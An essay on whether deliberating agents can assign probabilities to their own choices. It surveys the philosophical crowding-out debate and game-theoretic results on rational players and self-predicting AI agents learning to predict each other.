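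The dispute is about act credences. An act credence is an agent's degree of belief, expressed as a probability, that it will take an option it is still deciding about. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the thesis that it does. According to the weak version, people choosing among options cannot be certain that they will take a particular one, or that they won't. According to the strong version, they should not assign the options any probabilities. Wolfgang Spohn argued for the strong version in 1977, and Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends it against Rabinowicz.

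As Levi understands it, the crowding-out thesis covers only the options a person is choosing among now, so he does not object to your predicting what you will order next Tuesday. The thesis is also about what it is rational or meaningful to believe, not about how much computing a prediction takes. Lloyd's theorem implies that predicting one's own decisions must sometimes take longer than making them, but the crowding-out thesis would apply equally to someone with unlimited time and computing power.

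### Betting on one's own choice

One traditional way to measure credences is by the bets people would accept. If you think the probability of rain is 70 percent, you should pay up to 2.10 for a bet that pays 3 if it rains, and up to 7 for a bet that pays 10. Your betting rate is the highest price you would pay divided by the payout, or 0.7 in both cases.

Spohn argued that bets on one's own choices don't work like this. Suppose option a is worth 10 to you and option b is worth 8. Someone offers you a bet that pays S if you do b and costs qS. If you take the bet and do b, you end up with 8 + S − qS. This is better than doing a without the bet whenever

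q < 1 − 2/S.

| Payout if you do b | Price below which the bet is worth taking | Price divided by payout |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 98 | 0.98 |

If option a is better than option b by 2, a bet that you will do b is worth taking whenever its net gain is more than 2, since you can do b to win it. The odds you accept therefore depend on the stake, not on how likely you think you are to do b. If credences are betting rates, you have no credence in doing b.

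Rabinowicz points out that this calculation assumes you are certain to do b once you have bet on it. Suppose the bet pays 10 and costs 7.50. Taking it and doing b gives you 10.50, but taking it and doing a gives you 2.50. If there is a 10 percent chance that you will do a anyway, perhaps out of habit, taking the bet gives you 9.70 on average, which is less than the 10 you would get by refusing it and doing a. So your beliefs about what you will do matter unless you are certain of it, and the weak thesis rules out that certainty.

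A second version of the argument doesn't require certainty. Without a bet, you will probably do a. If someone offers you a good enough bet on b, you will probably take it and do b, so the offer changes the probability it was supposed to measure.

Rabinowicz agrees that people have no betting rates for the options they are deciding among, and concludes that credences are not always betting rates. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, supports this with an example that involves no deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. But if he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake trying to win it, and his confidence would drop. It would be strange to conclude that he has no opinion now about whether he will sleep.

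Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would measure act credences without affecting the choice. You agree to a price for a bet on b and commit to buying or selling the bet at that price, whichever the other party demands. You have no idea which it will be, so the commitment gives you no new reason to do b or to avoid it. Suppose your credence in doing b is 0.2 and the bet pays 10. At a price of 2, buying and selling both have an expected value of zero. At a price of 3, buying would lose you 1 on average, and at a price of 1, selling would. If you judge the commitment by its worse side, you will accept only a price of 2, which reveals your credence of 0.2. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so uncertain about what the other party will demand, so the arrangement is not a practical way to measure act credences, but it does show that they can have some connection to betting.

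### Levi's argument that only one option would be left

Levi's own argument uses a bet on the better option. Suppose someone offers you a bet that pays 5 if you do a and costs 4.90. You now have four options instead of two:

| | Take the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Do a | 10.10 | 10.00 |
| Do b | 3.10 | 8.00 |

Taking the bet and doing a is the best of the four, and would remain so at any price below 5. Your betting rate for a is therefore 1. If betting rates are credences, you are certain that you will do a. But Levi holds that b is an option for you only if you regard your doing it as a serious possibility, so b is no longer an option. The same would happen in every choice, so only the best options would count as options, and principles of rational choice would rule nothing out. Levi avoids this by rejecting credences about one's own acts.

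Rabinowicz objected that you may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them on its own. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but she won't want to accelerate if she is unsure whether she will change lanes. Similarly, someone who is unsure whether she will do action *a* might refuse to pay 4.90 for a bet on it.

Levi answers that "take the bet and do a" is one of the four options, so choosing it is enough to bring about both parts. Anyone who doubts they would go on to do a is not treating a as under their control. Levi thinks considering the bet on its own makes sense only for someone who isn't currently deciding whether to do a, and he agrees that such a person can assign a probability to doing a.

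This answer seems right about the choice in the table, but it implies that the betting rate for a is 1 for everyone who prefers a, so the rate doesn't measure anyone's confidence. Levi says his argument was always conditional on credences being betting rates. He accepts that a person could have act credences of some other kind without contradiction, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

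Hájek finds other gaps in the argument. Rational people may doubt that they will act rationally. Even if they are certain that they will choose the best option, they may not yet know which one it is. Someone who always packs a knapsack perfectly still has to work out which items go in. A diner who is certain not to order a glass of petrol could still order one if it were on the menu, so it is still an option in the ordinary sense of the word.

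### Whether act credences are of any use

Spohn had a simpler argument for the strong thesis, which doesn't involve bets. People choose the option they like best, however probable or improbable their choosing it may be. The usual formula for the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(s | A) · u(A, s),

where the sum is over the possible states of the world s. The formula uses the probability of each state given the act and the value of the act in that state. The probability of A itself doesn't appear, so Spohn saw no sense in attributing such a probability to the person choosing.

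Rabinowicz replies that a belief can be useless for a purpose without being harmful. If you had good evidence yesterday that you would choose an option, starting to deliberate today does not undermine that evidence. Assigning probabilities to your own choices can also save effort, because there is little point in thinking hard about an unattractive option that you will almost certainly reject.

In some decisions, act credences do more than save effort. In a well-known example, a man knows that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait for him in that city. Death's predictions are reliable, so if the man thinks he will probably go to Aleppo, he should think Death is probably waiting there, which makes Damascus look safer. But as he becomes more inclined to go to Damascus, he should think it more likely that Death is there instead. If he always considers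 Death as likely to be in a city as he is, he stops changing his mind only when he gives each city a probability of 50 percent. It would be hard to describe this process without act credences. According to Hájek, Brian Skyrms developed it into a general theory in 1990, in which people deliberate by repeatedly raising their credence in the options that currently look better than average.

Giving up act credences also means giving up many other probabilities. Suppose Hájek is deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. The probability he gives to her worrying must then equal the probability he gives to going to Iraq. On the strong thesis, he can't have an opinion about how likely she is to worry until he has chosen.

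Levi accepts consequences of this kind. He applies the thesis to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand. Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both. Suppose you think you will take one box with probability 0.9 if the predictor predicted this, and with probability 0.1 if it predicted that you would take both. If you also think there is a 75 percent chance that it predicted one box, your probability of taking one box has to be

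0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7.

Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, and that rival theories of rational choice therefore can't conflict in it. But people seem to understand the problem, and they have argued for decades about what to do in it. Levi's conclusion therefore counts against the strong thesis at least as much as against Newcomb's problem.

### "I probably will, so I should"

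Another worry is that people who assign probabilities to their own options might treat those probabilities as reasons. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White considers someone who is deciding whether to get out of bed and thinks they will probably stay there. This prediction can't sensibly count against staying. If they decided to get up because of it, they would no longer be likely to stay, and their reason for getting up would be gone. The prediction doesn't count in favor of staying either, since the choice is still theirs.

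The decision theorist James Joyce agrees that reasoning from "I probably will" to "I should" is always fallacious, but he doesn't think we have to stop assigning probabilities to our own acts to prevent it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote his reply that we only have to keep an act's probability out of the calculation of its expected utility. The formula above already does this.

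"Always" may be too strong. Askell (2019) points out in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* that someone might enjoy acting contrary to predictions, including their own. Suppose a is worth 10 to you and b is worth 8, but doing whichever you thought less likely is worth an extra 3. If you expect to do a, then b is worth 8 + 3 = 11 and you should do b. If you expect to do b, then a is worth 10 + 3 = 13 and you should do a. Neither calculation is mistaken, because your expectation affects how much you will enjoy each option. But you are now both the agent and the predictor in the diagonal argument, so you can't predict your choice with confidence and also act on your preferences.

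### Beliefs that make themselves true

Joyce thinks that deliberation requires you to assign probabilities to your own possible acts. As Liu and Price describe his view, you become more confident that you will decide on an act as it comes to look better, and less confident as it comes to look worse. On this view, deliberation normally ends when you are certain what you will decide, and you make the decision by becoming certain.

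Raising your confidence in something because you would like it to happen is usually wishful thinking. Joyce argues that beliefs about your own decisions are an exception because they make themselves true, so each increase in confidence provides evidence for itself. He infers that, while deciding, free agents may ignore their earlier evidence about what they are likely to do, which he calls the evidential autonomy thesis.

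Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi hardly disagree. Levi uses "prediction" to mean a belief based on ordinary evidence about what a person will do. Joyce's self-fulfilling beliefs are not predictions in this sense, and Levi would probably call them intentions. Both think that people don't decide what to do by looking at evidence about what they will do.

Other disagreements also depend on definitions. In Frank Ramsey's 1926 theory, a credence is a disposition to choose some gambles over others. That theory excludes act credences, because a bet on your own choice only adds a reward to one of the options. But suppose your phone estimates from your past orders that you will choose red wine with probability 0.7. If we count you and the phone as one agent, that agent has an act credence.

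Liu and Price still think that the thesis has a sound core, which they explain using what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you try to remember what you thought. But if they ask whether you believe that it is raining now, you look out of the window, and so answer a question about your belief by answering one about the weather. The philosopher Richard Moran, whose account they follow, thinks that the same holds for action. You normally answer "What am I going to do now?" by considering what would be good to do, and you thereby learn what you will do without studying yourself.

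*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) illustrates this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks the guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The guest can sensibly answer both, by making a decision about today and a forecast about tomorrow. His forecasts are always wrong, so after a week the owner sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to order it today. The second question now seems to repeat the first.

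Hájek finds it odd that a person's credences should vanish when deliberation begins and reappear when it ends. He also thinks that deliberators know more than onlookers about what they will do, since only they can notice a slight inclination toward the red wine. Liu and Price reply that gaps in credence are common. Suppose a detective was 75 percent confident that the butler did it, then found an important clue and is still thinking it over. Reporting her credence as 75 percent would be misleading, and there is no new figure yet. The comparison is imperfect because someone choosing a wine, unlike the detective, may have no new evidence. Liu and Price rely on transparency to explain why deliberation creates a gap even then.

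### Being certain and still having to decide

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, agrees that predicting and deciding differ because they answer different questions. Evidence about how likely you are to do something helps answer whether you will do it, while the advantages of doing it help answer whether to do it. But she denies that people have to set aside the answer to one question while they consider the other.

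In one of her examples, your closest friend is confident that you will decide to adopt a child, and you are confident too because you trust your friend's judgment of you. You still haven't decided, because the decision is complicated and you don't yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to. As you come to see them that way, you don't need to forget the prediction. If anything, you become more confident that your friend knows you well.

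In another example, you pay neuroscientists to put a chip in your brain that makes sure you will decide to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One morning the weather is bad, and you decide to stay on the couch. You remain confident that the scientists will somehow change your mind, and at 7:30 you think, "eh, fine, I'll go for a walk." Your confidence didn't get you off the couch, because you still had to decide to go, but it didn't prevent you from deciding either.

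Hieronymi thinks that people confuse being certain of an outcome with being unable to affect it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 percent chance of developing an incurable disease, whatever they do. The outcome is uncertain, but they have no decision to make about it. Someone who is sure they will marry their partner is certain of an outcome that depends entirely on their decision.

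These cases are good evidence against the weak thesis, at least if "options" has its ordinary meaning of things a person is able to do. They also count against a strict reading of transparency. The guest who wants toast may have only his own reasons for having it to consult, but a person can also keep someone else's forecast in mind while deciding. Levi could still insist that nothing is an option for someone who is certain not to do it, but he would be stipulating what "option" means.

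### Planning around one's own expected failures

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova criticizes Hájek for relying on easy choices, such as which wine to order. The tension is clearer when someone decides to do something difficult. Suppose you are thinking about running a marathon, which takes months of training, and you have kept only 30 percent of your past exercise resolutions. Believing that you will keep this one seems to go against the evidence, but it is hard to see how you could sincerely resolve to do something you think you probably won't do. Vavova sees the same problem for women considering a career in philosophy, which they are much more likely than men to drop out of.

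Vavova compares the marathon with another that has a lottery for places, which you have a 30 percent chance of winning. A bookmaker who knew the facts would offer the same odds on your running in either race. But you can decide to keep training, whereas the lottery's result isn't up to you. Treating the first race like the second is therefore a mistake, and it may cause you to fail. She concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction but doesn't crowd it out.

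Vavova is right that the two 30 percent chances call for different responses. But this doesn't support the strong thesis, as she recognizes. She says smokers who want to quit should take the failure rate into account, for example by getting support and not trying to quit at a stressful time. Keeping up months of training is also a long series of future choices, and Levi doesn't object to assigning probabilities to those.

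White asks how far people may go in planning around choices they expect to make badly. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to write a review but predicts he will put it off and never write it. Suppose accepting the invitation and writing the review is worth 10, declining so someone else can write it is worth 6, and accepting without writing anything is worth 0. If he thinks there is a 30 percent chance he would write it, accepting has an expected value of 3, so he should decline. This reasoning is consistent with the crowding-out thesis because, as White notes, Procrastinate is using a prediction about a later choice to make a different choice now.

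The philosopher Berislav Marušić objects that people who predict their own voluntary conduct from evidence are being evasive, because they treat it as if it were not up to them. White disagrees. In his example, you know that if you phone your mother on Mother's Day, you will probably say something cruel. You may be unable to settle today how you will talk to her once she has annoyed you, because you don't trust yourself to keep a resolution. You can admit this and still accept that you would be responsible for whatever you said. Sending an email instead may be the right thing to do.

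But White also thinks calculating expected values permits too much. Suppose Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Keeping it forever is worth 10, telling it now to impress a popular crowd is worth 2, and letting it slip later for no benefit is worth 0. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and gives himself a 10 percent chance of keeping this one. Staying silent now then has an expected value of only 1, so by this calculation he should betray his friend at once.

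White explains the difference by looking at the reasons for taking the second-best option. You email your mother to avoid hurting her, which is also a reason to phone and be kind rather than phone and be cruel. Pierre's reason for talking now is that it would make him popular. Loyalty to his friend already outweighed that reason, and it gains no weight from his expectation that he will be disloyal later. White therefore proposes an anti-opportunism constraint, under which people may use predictions of their own failures to limit the damage, but not to gain something they would have had to give up if they were more reliable. Under this rule, Professor Procrastinate may decline so that the book gets its review, but he may not count it in favor of declining that he could take a holiday he would have missed by writing the review.

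The rule doesn't settle every case. White imagines a smoker called Patty who is trying to quit but keeps a nearly full pack of cigarettes, because she will probably start again and a new pack would cost $10. The rule doesn't forbid keeping the pack, since saving money is compatible with quitting for good, but keeping it makes her more likely to fail. An expected-value calculation may be enough to show her mistake. If quitting is worth $10,000 to her and throwing the pack away makes success even one percentage point more likely, doing so gains her $100 on average and costs her at most $10. White is unsure whether this is the whole explanation or whether people should also give priority to actions that help them keep their resolutions.

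### Whether free choice limits prediction by others

Askell makes a separate claim, that deliberation *limits* prediction. If an agent is free to choose, even someone with full information about the agent and the situation can't always predict what the agent will do, even if the agent doesn't choose at random. This claim is weaker than the crowding-out thesis because it allows that people can often predict their own choices. It is also broader, since it applies to predictions by anyone.

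Her example is a machine that predicts people's next actions with 99 percent accuracy. One of its subjects, Bob, rebels against predictions. If he is told the probability that he will do something is 50 percent or more, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. When Bob doesn't see the machine's predictions, it predicts him as accurately as it predicts anyone else. The researchers then ask what he will do if they show him the prediction. Either the machine will be wrong, or Bob will for some reason fail to rebel.

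Askell considers denying that Bob can rebel against a prediction. She finds this more plausible for self-prediction, because Bob may be unable to avoid predicting his action correctly between forming the intention and acting on it. When somebody else makes the prediction, she thinks it more reasonable to accept that it can't always be accurate. She adds that this may not matter much, since the problem arises only when a prediction influences the predicted action.

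Bob's case is a version of the diagonal argument. The argument doesn't require Bob to be free, since it also applies to the lamp that reverses announcements, which has no freedom. As with the lamp, the researchers can still predict what Bob will do if they keep their forecast secret.

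## Two rational players trying to predict each other

An onlooker can keep a forecast secret, but a player in a game has to act on it, and the other player sees the action. In matching pennies, players A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same time. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they differ. When A expects B to play heads, A plays heads. Over many rounds, B can learn how A forms these expectations and play tails whenever A expects heads, making A's forecasts wrong.

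An agent that ignores its observer gets easier to predict as the observer collects more data. In matching pennies, each player's best choice depends on what they expect from the other, so when one player learns something and adjusts, the other has something new to learn. (In the knapsack games with a leader and a follower, only the follower responds to a move.)

If the prize is always a dollar, the game has one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose heads with probability 1/2. Each player can predict the exact probability of the other's next move, but not the move itself. The results below use the weaker standard of predicting probabilities.

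### When neither player knows what the other wants

Foster and Young (2001) change the prizes in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. If both pennies show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If only A's penny shows heads, A buys B a coke, and if only B's does, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes these prizes, so neither can work out the equilibrium.

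Suppose both players care only about the current round, and B has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, ending with heads. A expects tails next and plays tails. If B forecasts well, B expects this and plays heads, so A's forecast is wrong. The same problem arises whenever the forecasts make both players certain what to do. Both forecasts can be roughly right only if at least one player randomizes.

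A rational player randomizes only when both options are exactly equally good. Suppose the record so far leads B to expect heads from A with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if

0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake),

where u is B's utility for each outcome. The left side is the value of playing heads and the right side the value of playing tails. If B's utilities are random draws from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy this equation exactly is zero. Different records lead to different forecasts, but only finitely many records are possible after any number of rounds, so the probability stays at zero. At least one player therefore forecasts badly in every round.

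James Jordan had used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead. Such players are harder to analyze because they might settle into predictable patterns of reward and punishment that involve no randomizing.

In the theorem, players are rational if, after every possible history, their strategy maximizes their expected discounted payoff given their own forecasts. Each forecast gives the probabilities of the opponent's next move. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts goes to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts. The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the available actions. Before play starts, each payoff changes by a random amount between −λ/2 and λ/2, and each player sees only their own payoffs. If λ is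 small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium.

For matching pennies, the proof assumes that both players learn to predict and derives a contradiction.

1. If both learn, there is eventually a stretch of m rounds in which both are very likely to forecast almost correctly.
2. What one player wins, the other loses, apart from the small random changes. Each can also get about zero on average by flipping a coin. With nearly correct forecasts, neither can therefore expect much more than zero.
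3. If one player were almost certain to choose heads, the other would expect to win nearly 1 in that round, which contradicts step 2. Both players must therefore randomize throughout the stretch.
4. A player who does this must be indifferent between m rounds of heads and m rounds of tails. Slightly increasing the player's payoffs from heads would break this indifference, because if m is large, what happens afterwards matters too little to make up the difference. With the other payoffs held fixed, at most one size of increase produces indifference, and the probability of drawing exactly that size is zero.

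The theorem places no limit on the players' memory or calculation, so unlimited computing power wouldn't help them predict each other. It also holds for any starting beliefs and any learning rule based on the observed moves. An outsider who knew both players' payoffs and forecasting rules could do better. Players who care only about the current round almost always have a single best move, so the outsider could calculate every move in advance.

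Even an outsider without this information may be able to predict averages. Suppose each player in a game like matching pennies assumes that the other will keep choosing heads as often as in the past, and plays the best response. The long-run frequencies of their choices then approach the equilibrium, although neither player learns to forecast the other's next move.

The theorem depends on players being *exactly* rational. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and λ is 0.02. If both players flipped coins forever and expected each other to, their forecasts would be perfect, and each would give up at most 0.01 per round compared with the best response. The theorem rules this out because a rational player would take even that tiny gain, but players who ignored such small gains could predict each other perfectly.

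### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, found a condition under which rational players learn to predict each other. In an infinitely repeated game, each player knows their own payoffs, starts with probabilities for the strategies the others might follow, and updates these by Bayes' rule. If every player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow, the players' forecasts become accurate and play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

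The grain of truth, meaning the probability w that a player initially gives the opponent's true strategy, can be tiny. The player's forecasts give any sequence of moves at least w times its true probability, so the expected total loss from bad forecasts is at most log₂(1/w) bits over the whole game, or about 20 bits if w is one in a million. Giving a probability of one half to a move that was certain adds one bit of loss, so the player can expect to make at most about 20 such errors, even in an infinite game.

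Kalai and Lehrer's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best response is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, then defect first. This is a strategy of the same kind, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) says that this no longer holds if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, because the best response is then not among the strategies they consider possible.

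The condition also fails for some natural beliefs about matching pennies with unknown payoffs. Suppose each player thinks the other chooses by tossing a coin of unknown bias. After any number of rounds, each player almost certainly prefers one side and plays it for sure. Neither is tossing a coin, so both have assigned probability zero to the way the other actually plays.

### Why optimizing makes the grain hard to supply

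In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1996) argues that this difficulty is general. A player can't learn to predict every possible opponent because, by the diagonal argument, every forecasting rule has a contrary opponent who makes its forecasts wrong by at least one half in every round.

Players can therefore be prepared for only some strategies, which Nachbar calls conventional. He asks whether players could learn to predict every conventional strategy and also always have a conventional best response. To avoid assuming an equilibrium from the start, he requires the conventional set to be "neutral". A neutral set doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats both players alike, and contains trivial variants of its members, such as a strategy with left and right swapped. For every randomizing strategy it includes, it also includes a deterministic one that takes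 only actions the randomizing one might take. For example, the strategies that remember at most the last five rounds form a neutral set.

Nachbar proves that no neutral set meets both demands in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many other games. In matching pennies, suppose A has a deterministic conventional strategy. B can follow a simple variant of it that always beats A, and neutrality makes this variant conventional too. If A could learn to predict the variant, A would foresee the losses and play differently, so the original strategy wasn't a best response. Randomizing doesn't help, because if a randomizing strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy that takes only actions the randomizing one might take.

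A player prepared for every opponent with a five-round memory will need a longer memory to exploit what they learn, and the opponent isn't prepared for that. In the version published in 1997, each player ends up with a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. Adding these strategies to both players' beliefs may not help, because the best responses can then change again.

Nachbar's argument allows for players who both optimize and predict each other correctly, as they do at a Nash equilibrium. But in his view, being open-minded isn't enough to get them there, so their beliefs may have to be partly coordinated before the game begins. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar asks for too much, because players need to be able to learn optimal play but not every conventional strategy. Norman shows that this weaker requirement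 can be met in an important class of games, including coordination games, where players gain by matching each other's choices.

### Reflective oracles

Players who are programs might try to predict each other by simulation. But if A simulates B while B simulates A, neither simulation ever finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed a way around this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A reflective oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves. Given a program and a number p, it reports whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than p:

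- if the true probability is above p, it answers yes;
- if the true probability is below p, it answers no;
- if the two are exactly equal, it may answer at random.

Leike and colleagues explain how the last rule handles a program designed to contradict the oracle. The program queries the oracle on whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answered yes 60 percent of the time, the program would output 1 only 40 percent of the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability one half, and the rule lets the oracle answer at random in that case.

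The defiant program is now as predictable as a coin toss. It can't do what Nachbar's contrary opponent does, because that requires the exact forecast. The oracle only compares probabilities, and it may answer randomly when they are equal.

Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a large set of strategies that supplies the grain of truth. The set contains every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out, and the best responses of players who are uncertain which of these strategies they face. To choose between two actions with values V₁ and V₂, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2, then asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half. The oracle answers yes if the first action is better and no if the second is better. If they are equally good, the oracle may randomize its answer, so rational players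 can end up randomizing in the right proportions.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) complete the proof that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to these players when they know the game. They also explain why the earlier impossibility results don't apply. The set of strategies isn't neutral in Nachbar's sense, because some of its randomizing strategies have no deterministic counterpart in the set. Foster and Young's result requires payoffs that can be any real number in a range, while this construction covers only a countable collection of games and strategies. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equally good, a coincidence that has probability zero in Foster and Young's setting.

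Players who don't know what game they are playing may never learn to play it well. Leike and colleagues describe two players who don't know they are playing matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the time and could win every round, but it never tries because both players are convinced that any departure from their routine would permanently reduce their reward to zero. Players in unknown games can avoid this problem with Thompson sampling. They pick one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, act as if it were true for a while, and then pick again. The probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best response then approaches 1.

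No program can fully implement a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate one more and more closely, but it cannot in general tell how close it is. The players must also all use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues call a critical assumption that is hard to justify. Many different reflective oracles exist, and sharing one settles in advance how to resolve the players' circular questions about each other. This is arguably a form of the prior coordination that Nachbar wanted a theory of learning to avoid.

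### Agents that predict themselves along with the world

The shared oracle is easier to accept when an agent uses it to predict both itself and its surroundings. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study such agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. An ordinary Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment and updates them on what it observes. An agent in their paper has hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which describes the agent's own actions as well as what it will observe. It also updates on its own actions, because they are evidence about which universe it is in.

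To choose an action, the agent works out what it would believe after taking each one, then picks the action with the highest expected reward under those beliefs. In the simplest version, it plans only one step ahead and predicts its own behavior after that. Because each of its past actions was an improvement found this way, it learns to expect similar improvements in the future. Under further assumptions, its behavior approaches that of an agent that plans indefinitely far ahead, with self-prediction replacing much of the search.

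The agent must give every action a nonzero probability, because it can't calculate what follows from an action with probability zero. This resembles the weak version of the crowding-out thesis, that people can't be certain what they will choose. But it contradicts the strong version, because the agent assigns probabilities to its own actions throughout.

This changes what the agent does when it meets a copy of itself in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent thinks there is a probability s that its opponent is a copy that will make the same choice. Otherwise, the opponent cooperates half the time, whatever the agent does. If the agent's own choice isn't evidence about whether the opponent is a copy, the expected payoffs are:

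- cooperate: 3 × (1 + s)/2 = 1.5 + 1.5s;
- defect: 5 × (1 − s)/2 + 1 × (1 + s)/2 = 3 − 2s.

Cooperating is better if s is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. An agent that treats the opponent's choice as independent of its own would always defect, because defecting yields 2 more if the opponent cooperates and 1 more if the opponent defects.

Self-prediction alone doesn't produce this cooperation. Self-AIXI, an earlier theoretical agent by Catt and colleagues, also predicts its own actions, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it can't infer anything about its opponent's choice from its own. Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperate because they link these beliefs and follow evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, and defecting doesn't cause the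 copy to defect.

Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential theory because it allows new ways to cooperate and because it fits current AI models, which estimate what is likely to follow a given action. Neither reason settles which theory is rational, and a causal decision theorist would still say the agent passes up a better payoff.

How much the agents cooperate also depends on their starting beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues give simpler universes a higher initial probability. Two copies of one program take less text to describe than two unrelated programs of the same length, so the agents start out inclined to think that others resemble them. The researchers meet the grain-of-truth condition by extending reflective oracles, or with an alternative of their own, and prove that the agents' forecasts of what actually happens become accurate. But the agents may never test what would follow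 from the actions they avoid. Two agents could keep cooperating because each believes the other would defect if it did, even if that belief is false.
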